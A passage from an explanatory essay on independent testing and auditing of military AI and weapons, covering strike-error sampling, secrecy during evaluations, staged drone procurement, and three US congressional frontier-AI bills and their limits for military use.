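- what the operator saw and decided, how long it took and any warning they dismissed
- whether the weapon launched, and what later damage assessment found.

The software can save most of this automatically, so operators wouldn't have to press a button during an attack, as Patriot crews did in 1991. The records also need to include failed launches and targets that crews rejected, or the calculated success rate will be too high.

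Auditors can estimate the error rate by investigating a random sample of attacks instead of all of them. If they choose 100 at random from 1,000 and find that three hit the wrong target, the true error rate is probably between about 0.6% and 8.5%. That range is wide, but nobody outside the Pentagon knows even that much about the strikes on Iran. The auditors must choose the sample themselves, because a unit that picks its own examples will probably pick attacks that went well.

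### Keeping secrets during a check

The buyer can follow this plan without publishing how to hide a launcher. The evaluators need clearance, a need-to-know, secure rooms and access to the raw data, but their careers and budgets shouldn't depend on the programme. The 2025 cuts to DOT&E saved money by reducing the secure rooms and data support that such a check needs.

The evaluators can also prove later that nobody changed the rules. Before the test, they calculate a digital fingerprint of the plan, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. They publish the code and keep the plan secret. When the plan becomes public years later, anyone can recalculate the code and see whether it matches. The same method can reveal changes to combat records, but it can't show that the original entries were true.

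Officials can publish some facts immediately. An enemy gains little from learning that a system went through 366 trials, or that an independent team chose the conditions and considered the test adequate. The conditions in which the system failed can stay secret until engineers fix the fault or the military retires that version. Setting a date to review the secrecy would help, because officials otherwise have little reason to release a bad result.

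American law already requires the director of DOT&E to give Congress an unclassified version of the annual report. POGO points to another law that requires the Pentagon to make such reports public, and says the removal of the old reports in July 2026 appears to have broken federal law.

A small country may have trouble finding experts with security clearance who have never worked for the seller. It could ask an ally's laboratory to run the test, though the ally may sell a competing weapon or want to keep its data on enemy forces secret. An evaluator with a known conflict of interest is better than none if a second team can check the scores.

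### Does testing delay useful weapons?

Hegseth's argument deserves an answer, because even a well-tested weapon is useless if it arrives after the war. Buying in stages can reduce the conflict between speed and testing. In *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, Herbert Lin recommends that programmes set points at which they must either show progress or stop, bring in independent reviewers and red teams early, and spend more only as the results improve.

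Suppose an army wants 1,000 attack drones at $50,000 each. If it buys 100 first and they turn out to be useless, it loses $5 million instead of $50 million. If they work, troops may have to wait three months for the other 900, which would hit about 270 targets at a hit rate of 30%. That delay does little harm in peacetime, but in a war people could die because of it. The army could shorten the delay by paying the factory to prepare for the full order while the tests continue, much as the Bureau of Ordnance did with the proximity fuze.

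Lin also wants units to experiment for themselves with cheaper systems, but only with equipment that costs a thousandth as much as a ship or less. American soldiers in Vietnam put scrap armour and machine guns on trucks to protect convoys, and the Army officially adopted a later version in Iraq. Lin estimates that local innovation almost certainly gets less than 1% of the $384.3 billion the Pentagon has for research and procurement in 2026.

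Local trials let units adapt quickly, but each trial is too small to measure accuracy well. A unit that hits 12 targets with 15 drones knows only that its true hit rate is probably between 52% and 96%. If 20 units each record 15 shots in the same way and average the same hit rate, their 300 shots narrow the range to between 75% and 84%. The army would need little more than a shared form to get a reliable figure while still adapting quickly.

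This approach suits a drone that attacks vehicles at the front, because the crew can usually see when it misses and stop using it. It suits target-selection software much less well, because the staff may never learn that a building they approved as a target was a school, and the people inside did not agree to take part in an experiment. The buyer should finish the tests with planted errors before anyone uses this software in a real attack, even if that takes longer.

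GAO's recommendations also suggest that testing and speed conflict less than Hegseth implied. Much of the delay comes from finding faults after production has begun. Testers who join at the start can find some faults earlier, when fixing them means changing only a drawing or a few lines of code.

### The proposals in Congress

As of 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI models, but none had become law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

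| Proposal | Who would test the models | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Government approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government safety standards before internal or external use |

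The SAFE AI Act would do the most about sellers that test their own products. Its evaluators would see models that a company uses only internally, and companies would be liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. The government could also require "meaningful human oversight" and limit how fast a model's abilities grow. But most of the measures would not start for 18 months, and companies could replace their models several times in that period.

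The FRONTIER Act began as a bipartisan bill in July. That version included independent audits and reports of serious safety incidents, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Incident reports would help a military buyer, since a failure in a hospital or bank may reveal a weakness that also matters in a command post.

As Hashim and colleagues describe them, none of the three bills would set up tests of military use, because they regulate the companies that develop frontier models, not the armed forces that use them. The bills could still affect the military indirectly, since the Pentagon buys models from the same companies. The SAFE AI Act would probably cover the most, because its tests would come before any deployment, not only before public release. But Hashim and colleagues don't say whether any of the bills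 would cover a version supplied only to the Pentagon, and a national security exemption could exclude it. The smaller recognition programs that guide drones would probably fall outside all three bills because they aren't frontier models.

The White House has given frontier AI developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. These auditors can examine how a company builds and protects its model, but a general safety audit wouldn't show whether an officer using the model would notice an outdated target file.

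Military use of AI falls more naturally under defence legislation. The 2026 defence act includes provisions on how the armed forces and intelligence agencies assess and use AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*. GAO has suggested that Congress consider whether to require DOT&E to oversee middle-tier and classified programmes. If DOT&E had enough staff, this requirement could cover targeting software that none of the three AI bills would cover.
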